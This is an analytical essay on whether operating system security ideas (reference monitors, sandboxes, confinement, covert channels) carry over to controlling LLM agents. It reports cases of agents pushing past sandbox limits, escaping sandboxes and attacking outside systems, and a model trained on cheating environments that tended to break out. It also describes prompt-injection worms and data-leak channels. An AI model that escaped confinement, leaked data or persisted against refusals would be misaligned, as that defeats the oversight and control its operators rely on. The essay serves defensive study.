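# Operating system metaphors in the control of AI agents: what they clarify and what they hide

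## How operating systems control programs, and how agents came to be described the same way

An operating system runs a computer's other programs, shares the machine among them and limits what each one can access. An LLM agent is software that connects a large language model (LLM), which on its own only produces text, to tools that can read files, run commands or send messages, and runs the two in a loop until it reaches some goal. Since 2023, engineers have borrowed operating system terms to describe agents, including kernels, system calls (for tool calls), privilege rings (for instructions), sandboxes and kill signals.

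Some of this language is only figurative. In operating systems, though, these words name mechanisms with known guarantees, so someone who hears that an agent runs "in a sandbox" may reasonably assume that the same guarantee applies. Whether it does depends on how the mechanism works, so it helps to look at an example first.

### A program writes a file

Suppose a small script fetches next week's weather forecast and saves it as a spreadsheet. When its owner starts it, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, keeps a record of each process, including which user it runs for. For each process, the kernel also keeps a table that maps the process's memory addresses to locations in physical memory. The hardware uses that table to translate addresses at every memory access, so the script has no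 address that leads to another program's memory.

The script can compute freely within its own memory, but it cannot access the disk itself. The processor always runs at a privilege level, called a ring. The kernel runs in ring 0, the most powerful. On ordinary PCs, applications run in ring 3, where the processor blocks any instruction that would control a device or change the memory tables. To save its file, the script therefore has to make a system call, a request for the kernel to do something the program may not do itself. The script puts the file's name and the kind of access it needs in an agreed place, then executes a special instruction that, in a single step, raises the processor to ring 0 and jumps to an entry point the kernel fixed in advance. The jump is necessary because a program that could raise its privilege and then continue with its own next instruction would have full control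 of the machine.

The kernel now looks up the script's user in its own records, without relying on the program to identify the user, and checks that user against the file's permissions. If the permissions do not allow access, the script gets an error code. If they do, it gets a small number that stands for the open file, and it passes that number and the bytes to write in a further system call. The number works much like a capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The script cannot gain access to other files by making up numbers, because a number only works if the kernel has already entered it in that process's table.

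If the owner presses Ctrl-C, the kernel sends the process a signal, a message that interrupts it. A program can handle some signals itself, for instance by saving its work first, but Unix-like systems have one that it can neither catch nor ignore. The owner could also have started the script in a sandbox, an environment that limits which resources a program can see and affect. The sandbox might allow access to only one folder and the weather service's network address. Any attempt by the script to write to another folder would then fail, even if the owner is allowed to write there.

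The checks in this sequence cover whose authority a process runs under, which resource it names and what kind of access it requests, but not what the script is for.

### What the check depends on

By the early 1970s commercial machines had several of these parts, but people still broke into them. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, so it commissioned a study that became the standard reference on the subject. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for an expert panel, reported that the designers of existing systems had "never considered other than a benign environment". Their controls caught accidents but did little to stop a user who meant harm. None of the known attempts by "tiger teams" to penetrate such systems had failed.

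The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, resources along the top and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for whatever implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the checked program can alter is worth nothing.
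- It must run every time. If some software is exempt, that software has become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether the first two hold.

The study applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write anything on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson cited the successful break-ins as evidence that the system could be tampered with.

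The demand for smallness applies to what later writers call the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Researchers have since met that demand with seL4, a small kernel that they proved correct. The kernels on most people's computers are much larger than GCOS III, and nobody has verified a whole one. The comparison with agents therefore uses a standard that ordinary operating systems approach but do not fully meet. That standard is also limited in scope, because the study assumed that the system knows who its users are, that the hardware works and that nobody steals the disks.

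A monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, even one that grants far too much. The companion principle, least privilege, limits what the policy should grant. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The weather script only needs to write one file, but on most personal computers it can, by default, do nearly everything its owner can. A sandbox removes those extra privileges, but an agent running on such a computer starts without one by default.

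### An agent writes the same file

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use almost this very errand, a weather forecast saved to a spreadsheet, to explain how an agent runs. Their subject is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that lives on its user's own computer, and its relatives, but the loop is common to nearly all agents. Around the model sits the harness, ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. (They call it the runtime.)

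The harness waits for an event, here a message from the user. It collects the session so far, a description of each available tool, and any stored notes that seem relevant, such as where the user lives. It assembles a system prompt from these, adds the user's request, and sends the list of messages to the model.

The model returns a tool call, a structured text request for an action, which names the weather tool and gives a place and dates. The request has no effect until the harness parses it and queries the weather service. The harness then appends the reply to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. With the forecast in its input, the model returns another tool call, which gives the name and contents of a file to write. The harness writes the file and appends a confirmation. The harness sends the user an answer when the model's output signals that the task is complete, or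 when the loop reaches a preset maximum number of rounds.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by itself as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The harness therefore carries out every action, but it contains no plan for the task. A script's programmer fixes the order of its steps before anyone runs it, whereas an agent's model selects each step after receiving the results of the last, which can include text that strangers wrote.

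The file is still written through an ordinary system call. The harness is a process running under the user's account, so when it requests the write, the kernel checks that user's permissions and allows it. The kernel has no record that a model proposed the write, or of whether the idea came from the user's message or from a web page. A model's request therefore passes two checks, one in the harness and one in the kernel, and the kernel's check is based on the human owner's authority. People who compare tool calls to system calls are thinking of the harness's check. Kernels have been hardened over five decades of attacks, whereas agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years, according to Li and colleagues.

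### From memory management to agent kernels

The comparison caught on in the autumn of 2023. On 28 September the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that a language model was better seen as "the kernel process of a new Operating System" than as a chatbot, because it had begun to coordinate a browser, a code interpreter, files and several kinds of input (Karpathy, 2023). The fuller text, reprinted on the website WaytoAGI, adds that concepts from computer security carry over too, "with attacks, defenses and emerging vulnerabilities". In November Karpathy expanded on the idea in an introductory talk. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2023), the idea comes up at minute 42, and a section on security follows at minute 45. That section covers prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in its input written by someone with no authority to instruct it.

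The first system to apply the comparison, *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), used it to manage memory rather than to control agents. *MemGPT* treats a model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, as a computer's main memory and an outside database as the disk. Operating systems give programs the illusion of more memory than the machine has by moving data between the two, and MemGPT does the same with text. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters through function calls. When the window is full, the software removes older messages and leaves a summary of them. On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 scored 32.1% with only a summary of those conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT.

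The borrowed idea brings a real gain, but MemGPT changes who manages the memory. An operating system moves a process's data between memory and disk without the process's involvement, and usually without the process detecting it. In MemGPT, the model does much of this work itself, following instructions in its prompt. That is harmless enough in a memory system, but it would be an odd design for a protection system, which would then rely on the model to follow the rules meant to restrict it.

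*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* followed in December 2023 and spelled out Karpathy's version, in which the model is the kernel that breaks a user's request into smaller tasks and selects tools for them. In March 2024, *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented an actual kernel for agents, separate from the model. Agents in AIOS are applications that make system calls such as `mem_read`, `sto_write`, `tool_run` and `llm_generate`, the last of which requests the use of a model. The kernel queues these calls and can suspend a model partway through a sentence to give another agent a turn, then resume it where it stopped. Earlier frameworks tended to send prompts to the graphics processor until its memory ran out and then try again, which helps explain why AIOS ran agents up to 2.1 times faster. AIOS was designed mainly to deal with this congestion, though it also has an access manager that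 verifies an agent's rights before an operation.

Up to this point, engineers had mostly borrowed the part of the operating system that shares out resources, and they borrowed the part that protects those resources later. By 2026 the literature had split into three lines of work with little in common beyond their vocabulary.

Most authors build an operating system *for* agents, following AIOS. *AgentOS* (2026) replaces system calls with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and its kernel rations context windows and token budgets much as older kernels ration processor time. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, focus more on control. They argue that a process records what a program is executing and which resources it uses, but not what an agent intends or how far it has got. They add a layer above the ordinary kernel that treats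 everything the model produces as a proposal, and they put the model outside the trusted computing base. By August there were enough of these designs that *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) offered a reference architecture simply so that builders could state which responsibilities their "agent operating system" covers. Some builders used the term for a kernel on a single machine, others for a way to distribute work across many devices, and others for a scheme of governance.

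In *Quine* (2026), the independent researcher Hao Ke takes the opposite approach and runs agents on an existing operating system. Each agent is an ordinary process under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow. The kernel gives it an identity number, a parent process can start it and read its exit status, and the usual commands can limit or kill it. Ke objects that the "processes" in AIOS and its successors are typically objects or threads inside one real process, isolated only by software conventions. In Quine, the memory hardware isolates agents from one another. However, the process contains the harness, while the model runs on a provider's server. Ke calls the model a "stateless cognitive oracle" because it receives the whole conversation afresh with each request. Quine also keeps an agent's instructions and working material in separate channels, as Unix makes easy, but the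 harness then puts both into the same model's input. Ke accordingly says that the separation may reduce some risks of manipulation and does not call it a complete guarantee.

The remaining work analyses existing agents rather than building new systems. Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent on a developer's machine already is an operating system. An agent qualifies if it meets three criteria: it shares the host's resources among several activities, those activities reach the outside only through an interface that it controls, and it keeps state that shapes later sessions. A modern coding agent meets all three, while a plain chatbot meets none. They then check the agent for each mechanism listed in operating system textbooks, partly through experiments on three commercial products. Pirch and colleagues, who tested four OpenClaw-style agents, instead start from the agent's components and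 ask which part of an operating system each one resembles.

### Which part is the model?

Researchers disagree on that point. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), which surveys this literature, calls the disagreement a "metaphor conflict".

| Source | What the model is | What stands over it | What the role suggests about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | The kernel | Nothing | Everything else relies on it |
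| Mei and colleagues | A processor core | The AIOS kernel, which schedules it | It is a scarce resource to share fairly |
| Li and colleagues | The processor | The harness around it | A real processor is reliable, but this one's output is not |
| Pirch and colleagues | An untrusted user | The harness, as kernel | Every request needs a check |
| Ke | A remote adviser to a process (the agent is the process) | The ordinary kernel, which governs the process | The process may be faulty or hostile |

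Even a single author can use comparisons from different rows. In an undated interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Andrej Karpathy on AI architecture*, Karpathy describes the model as the CPU and text, images and audio as its peripherals.

The choice of role matters because each carries a different attitude about what to trust. A kernel checks what the rest of the system does, and no part of the system has authority over it. If the model is the kernel, a successful prompt injection puts the attacker in ring 0, where nothing else in the system can overrule them. An operating system trusts its processor just as completely, although calling the model a processor sounds more modest. A chip that executed instructions other than the ones it was given would defeat any kernel. The processor role does usefully move suspicion onto the program, which here means the text in the context window. Anyone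 who can get text in there can, to some extent, program the machine, which is a fair description of prompt injection. But Li and colleagues have to add separately that the layers around this processor cannot rely on its output, a caveat that ordinary processors do not need.

Describing the model as an untrusted user rightly treats it with suspicion from the start, but creates a different problem. In an operating system, the user's rights also define what is allowed. Pirch and colleagues' scheme has a row for the model, the tools, the files and even the scheduler, but none for the human who owns the files and set the task. The model makes requests that are allowed or refused according to the human's rights, and a kernel that treats the two as one user cannot detect when a request conflicts with what the human wants.

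If the agent is a process, the kernel fully enforces that process's limits even if the program is buggy or malicious, but those limits apply only to the process. A kill signal stops the harness and the agent loop it runs, but not the model. The model keeps nothing between calls and will respond to the next process that sends it the same conversation.

Security writers disagree less in practice than the table suggests. Li, Pirch, Sharma and their co-authors all want the enforcing component outside the model, whatever they call the model. Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict similarly, with one plane for the model's probabilistic output and a separate, deterministic plane for control. The label still matters because people who learn that the model is the kernel before they learn the architecture will find it natural to write the security rules into the model's prompt.

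A more serious objection applies to every row. Sharma and Shah say that the old abstractions "assume bounded behavior and predictable interaction patterns", and that permissions presuppose users and services whose intent does not change. An agent revises its plans as it works. A stronger form of the objection would be that the whole vocabulary assumes that whatever is confined does not reason about its confinement.

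Operating system security has assumed an intelligent enemy since at least 1972, so the charge, stated that baldly, is historically wrong. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes a user who probes for flaws with false parameters and badly timed interruptions, and who uses the computer itself as a tool to break in. The panel called this threat the "malicious user", partly to avoid arguments about motive. Li and colleagues instead blame the makers of agents for adopting the functions of operating systems without the protections. They write that an operating system assumes a running program may be hostile, while the makers of agents treated the model as a cooperative component.

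Still, the enemy of 1972 was a person who studied the error codes and wrote a better program outside the machine, and the process only carried out that person's plan. When a harness refuses an agent's request, the refusal becomes input to the model that selects the next action, in the same run and with the same tools. The model can also address the person who approves its requests, and in many products it can write notes that later sessions load as instructions. This leaves a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that some of the borrowed mechanisms' guarantees hold only when the confined party does not reason about its confinement.

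## Sandboxes and hostile programs: what changes when the confined party plans

Sandboxes were designed for software that people have reason to distrust. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) lists games from unknown developers and downloads from dubious sites as typical candidates, and adds that security researchers run suspected malware in sandboxes to observe what it does. But as with Anderson's malicious user, a person planned any attack and the program only carried it out.

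An agent can do its own planning while it runs. If any part of the sandbox's guarantee depends on planning being finished before the program starts, the guarantee is weaker for agents. The best defence of comparing agents to hostile programs is that no part of the guarantee depends on this.

### A guarantee over every possible program

A reference monitor enforces a policy if, for every sequence of requests a confined program could issue, the part the monitor lets through complies with the policy. It makes no difference whether the sequence comes from a bug, a malware author, a random number generator, or a model that has spent six hours reasoning about the sandbox.

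Adapting to refusals does not help the agent either. An agent that changes its approach after each refusal still issues one sequence of requests, and the guarantee already covers that sequence. Planning helps the agent choose among the possible sequences but does not create new ones.

Secret keys give a concrete case. Willison (2026) describes a hosted sandbox in which programs never hold the keys they use. When code inside the sandbox reads the key for some outside service, it gets a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox puts the real key in, and does so only on requests to the address that the key is meant for. No program inside can read the key out of its own environment and leak it, however clever the program is, because the key is not there. (The program can still *use* the key, by sending that address whatever requests it likes. The guarantee does not cover that.)

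Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) makes the same argument. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or "a model finding a 'creative' path". Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have rejected outright a year earlier. Setting a hard limit on what the agent can reach caps the damage and doesn't require estimating the model's intentions.

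*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, applies the argument to agents most fully. It treats the model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about its behaviour, so the security argument should hold whether a prohibited action results from outside manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor itself. Every interface the model can reach therefore has to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel has to survive any system call a process can make. By this standard, an action that the monitor blocks is not a violation, however often the model attempts it.

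The argument is valid, but it is also conditional. Most of the disagreement about agents concerns the conditions.

### What the guarantee depends on

Every path to a protected resource has to pass through the monitor. An agent may have file tools, a command line, a browser and access to other services, and a service the sandbox permits may be able to do things the sandbox forbids. Checks spread across separate tools, like the per-tool path checks that Li and colleagues found in coding agents, are easy to get wrong. Willison distrusts lists of "safe" commands for a similar reason, and would rather assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed to do. He prefers deterministic sandboxes that operate outside the agent.

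The policy also has to be correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people wanted, and some of what they want may be impossible to write as a rule about actions.

The monitor and everything it relies on also have to work. People who want stronger isolation than a process sandbox gives often use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits who tested whether a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber could defeat this kind of barrier. The tester had expected the model to succeed, but "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt", and the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blames the amount of software exposed to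 attack, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases. The code that simulates a display is part of the trusted computing base even if the agent never needs a display, whereas Anderson's panel had asked in 1972 for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely.

The last condition is that there are no channels the designers did not intend. Computer scientists have known for half a century how hard this is to meet.

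### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs a service, a program that somebody else wrote, on confidential data. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service can still do harm in two ways. First, it can do its job badly. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, though wrong output at least leaves the customer with evidence. Second, it can leak the data to the service's owner, usually without any sign to the customer, and the confinement problem is how to prevent this.

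Lampson wanted a solution for "an arbitrary program", which is the same universal claim as in the worst-case argument. Many programs will fail to work under confinement, which is acceptable as long as none can leak.

He then listed ways to leak, and sorted the channels into three classes:

- **Storage channels** use anything that the service can alter and an outsider can read. A file is the obvious example. A less obvious one is a lock that prevents two programs from opening the same file at once: the service opens or closes the file, the outsider tries to open it, and the error message (or its absence) conveys one bit.
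- **Legitimate channels** carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since the amount charged can encode data.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information at all. The service alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another process on the same machine measures how much it slows down.

The slowdown is a noisy signal, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Suppose the service sends one signal per second and the receiver reads each one correctly 60% of the time. The channel's capacity is then $1 - H(0.4)$, or about 0.029 bits per signal, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Sending a 256-bit secret key would take at least about 8,800 signals, or two and a half hours. No access check would refuse anything, because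 the service uses only processor and disk time that it is entitled to use.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work, but he calls it "quite impractical" because even reading from a disk involves the supervisor (roughly, the kernel). A weaker rule lets the program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The trusted supervisor must then block every channel. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes masking, which means the customer decides in advance what goes into the channel. The customer computes the bill from a published price list, and the supervisor slows the program down or adds pointless disk accesses until the load matches a specification. Where masking would use too many resources, the customer can limit the channel's capacity and accept a small leak.

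All of this assumes a complete list of channels. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite, but doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. The worst-case defence therefore depends on a condition that operating systems researchers have never been able to certify for ordinary machines.

Agents make some parts of confinement easier and others harder. A covert channel needs a receiver who knows the code. Lampson's dishonest owner could design both ends, but an agent that nobody planted usually has no such partner, so the more exotic channels are probably a smaller concern than they are with malware, unless another agent is listening. Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless between calls, while many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Masking works much better for a bill than for an agent's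 work, because a customer can calculate what a bill should be, but nobody can specify in advance exactly what an agent's email or code should contain without doing the agent's work themselves.

Attacks on real agents suggest that this is a practical matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven of them by the security principles they violate, including least privilege and checking every request. The only principle that all eleven violate is keeping information from flowing where it should not.

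### One route or twenty

Protection is normally incomplete, so the practical question is how much harm a gap can do. Suppose a system has 20 routes to an effect that its policy forbids, such as sending a file to an outside address. The designers have tried to guard every route, but each has an independent 5% chance of being unguarded.

Suppose a sandbox has 20 possible routes out, each with an independent 5% chance of being unguarded. A program that tries one route succeeds 5% of the time, while an agent that tries all 20 succeeds about 64% of the time, because the probability that every route is guarded is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To bring the agent's success rate down to 5%, the designers would have to reduce the chance of a gap on each route to about 0.26%, roughly a twentieth of what it was.

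The same arithmetic applies to malware that carries 20 exploits, or to a patient human intruder who tries 20 routes by hand. But those attacks require someone who wants to break into this particular system and has the time, and most sandboxed programs have no such person behind them. An agent can put the same effort into a task that its user considers routine.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. The same team may have configured all of them, on top of the same kernel. If they all hold or fail together, the agent's chance of success stays at 5% however many it tries. Real systems will fall somewhere between full independence and this case.

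Each route is either guarded or not, and the 5% reflects the designers' uncertainty about which, not a new chance of success at each attempt. Even if the routes are independent, repeating an identical attempt on an unchanged system gains nothing. Copies of one sandbox have the same gaps, so for a company that starts thousands of agents in such copies, 64% is the chance that the sandbox has a gap. If it does, thousands of agents have a chance to find it.

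The number of routes can also grow beyond 20. Routes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and 20 routes make 190 pairs. An agent may also find a route that the designers never listed, which is Lampson's difficulty again.

The calculation also omits the possibility that failed attempts give the agent away, which helps the defender. If each refusal has a one-in-two chance of getting the run stopped, the agent's overall chance of success drops from 64% to about 10%. If that chance is one in five, the agent's overall chance of success is about 21%. Responding to refusals can therefore matter as much to an organisation's security as the guards themselves.

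### Why a refusal becomes an obstacle

The calculation assumes that the agent keeps trying. An ordinary script that gets a "permission denied" error prints it and exits, unless its programmer wrote a fallback. A system that selects actions by whether they lead to a goal will try the next most promising action, because the refusal rules out one action and leaves the goal unmet. It can do this without any hostility toward whoever set the limit.

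Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made an early general case for this, arguing that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will develop "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the published version of his talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), his example is a chess-playing robot, which he says will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all to serve its goal of playing chess, unless its designers are very careful. His argument depends mostly on his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. For a system that fits this definition exactly and has only chess as its goal, a prohibition matters only insofar as it affects which actions will work.

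Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move an agent between them, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

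They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, taken over a range of possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has power 1/2, the average of one such reward. A state where the agent can either stay, or move to a second state and stay there, has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

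The theorem is about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning at least half of those produced by shuffling one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. In a simplified case, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can end up in shutdown, in state A or in state B, and the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a hundred possible end states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which options that lead to more possible end states are optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, and they conjecture, without proof, that such policies also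 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

A sandbox removes states that an agent could otherwise reach, so leaving it will often be useful for many different goals. But the theorem only concerns moves that the environment allows. Turner and colleagues write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". If a monitor is complete, no available action leads out of the sandbox, and every optimal policy stays inside whatever the rewards are. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect agents to exploit gaps, but it does not weaken the worst-case argument.

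The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later addressed part of this gap in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which considers other ways of making decisions, from random choice to choices informed by learning.

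Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more basic objection to the counting, which is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling his values could easily reverse that preference, but it is not luck that he isn't a robber, because his upbringing did not give him his values at random. Training does not give an agent its values at random either.

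Thorstad also shows that the counting argument proves too much by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's method, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. Either adding Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, in which case we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

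Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For sandboxes, the relevant claim is only that an agent with an unfinished task will often try another route. His objections still apply to this weaker claim in one respect, because whether an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle or as an instruction to stop depends on how its developers trained it, and only observation can settle which it does.

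OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) compares a new internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, with its predecessors. When earlier models hit the limits of a sandbox, they "would simply stop and return to the user". The new one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one evaluation, it worked for an hour to get past a restriction and publish a result, a step on which earlier models had given up. According to OpenAI, the same persistence makes the model useful for hard problems. The company gives no rates, so the size of the change is unclear, but its direction fits the argument.

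OpenAI's account also suggests that persistence is only part of the explanation. Its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. So some of what looks like determination to get round a limit may be forgetting the limit. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it in limited form, with extra training and a monitor that follows the whole run. It says it has seen no serious circumvention since.

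An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points more directly to training as a cause. Researchers deliberately trained a large model further on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In tests where another model simulated every tool, the resulting model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic also warns that when a task cannot be completed, agents will often look for other ways to complete it, and it asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. A sandbox that happens to make the assigned task impossible can therefore prompt an agent to look for ways around the sandbox.

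### Whether system-level defences can hold capable models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers a natural objection to its own position: if capable agents search for gaps and every practical sandbox may have some, containment will fail as models improve. It cites Green (2026), *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, for this objection. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments. He wrote the post after agents that OpenAI was training and testing in 2026 got out of their sandboxes and broke into another company's systems. Staff had noticed some of the activity in May but did not act on it until July. Green thinks such events may be only a small part of a larger problem.

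The paper replies that the protections in that case did not meet the principles it recommends. Some requests avoided any effective check, runs that should have been isolated could communicate, and the agents could do more than their task required. The failure is therefore evidence against one implementation and does not show that containment is "inherently ineffective".

That is true, but only by definition. A complete monitor is one that nothing gets past, so any escape can be attributed to an incomplete monitor, and no incident could count against the principle. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build such a monitor around an agent that still does useful work, and know that they have succeeded. The paper concedes that building and validating these systems is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services, and that adapting a policy safely as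 an agent's needs change is an open problem.

People in security also disagree about how much these escapes depend on the strength of the model. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025, given a suitable harness, could escape from most networks in the same way. In his view, the incident surprised people only because they assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. If he is right, OpenAI borrowed too little from operating system security. The virtual machine test that Schneier reports is harder to explain this way, since a fairly careful engineer might well have chosen an off-the-shelf virtual machine as a barrier. The two views are compatible, though, because many sandboxes may be worse than people assume, while a strong model also defeats some that would have been good enough for ordinary software.

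There is also evidence of sandboxes holding. Anthropic ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach something outside that was off limits. Models did exploit various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was checking its own records, however, and it still moved its riskiest evaluations to stronger isolation. After separate incidents in outside testers' environments, it concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

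Capable models can also help the defender. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines so that it can fix the flaws they find. It asks outside testers to do the same before an evaluation, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. This lets the defender search for the 20 routes first and close any it finds. It helps most against agents about as capable as the one that did the searching, because a later, stronger model may find a route that the earlier one missed.

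*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rightly stresses another advantage of explicit policies. If enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning, engineers can forbid another action without permitting anything that was already forbidden, so they can tighten a policy step by step. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because improving one kind of behaviour may worsen another.

Green raises a different problem in a passage that Willison reproduces. He notes that agents in separate sandboxes had already influenced one another through shared storage, and asks the reader to replace that storage with email, chat and shared documents, and the agents with people's personal assistants. A message that takes over one assistant and gets it to pass the message on would spread like a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Lampson's rule was that whatever a confined program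 calls must be either confined or trusted, and an assistant that emails strangers' assistants cannot follow it. The worm could spread even if every sandbox enforced its policy perfectly, because an assistant's policy has to allow it to read and send messages.

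## Tool calls as system calls: what the comparison exposed

If a monitor covers every route to a resource, it does not matter how well an agent plans. In 2026 two research groups examined how close existing agents come to such complete coverage. In May, Pirch and colleagues attacked four personal assistants to see which attacks the assistants' protections would stop. In October, Li and colleagues took a list of operating system mechanisms and checked which of them coding agents have. Both groups used the comparison with operating systems to look for gaps, and their findings are the best argument for the comparison.

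### A checklist from the textbooks

Surveys of agent security usually classify threats by the kind of attack or by the part of the agent it targets. A list built that way tends to omit missing protections that nobody has exploited yet. Li and colleagues started instead from standard operating system textbooks, which gave them 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including files, scheduling, networking, identity and resource accounting. They then looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in agents' documentation, agents' source code and the research literature. They treat the model and its context window as the processor, so they left both out and examined only the harness and the parts of the host computer that it uses.

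Each mechanism received one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | It works essentially as it does in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in one file tool | 26 |
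| Missing | The search found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | It exists, but behaves so differently that the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state | 14 |

A fifth verdict, "novel", applies to nine mechanisms that also have one of the other verdicts, so it doesn't add to the total of 116. Six of the nine are also missing, two are mutated and one is degraded. A token limit, for instance, is missing, and it is also novel because tokens are a computing resource that costs money. Li and colleagues define "novel" as having no operating system analogue. That can't be literally true of mechanisms taken from an operating system textbook, so in practice the verdict marks familiar mechanisms whose agent versions raise problems the textbooks don't cover.

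The subsystem for system calls has five mechanisms, and they show where the comparison holds and where it breaks down. A kernel offers programs a fixed table of calls, and an agent's set of tools resembles it closely enough to count as isomorphic. The other four fare worse:

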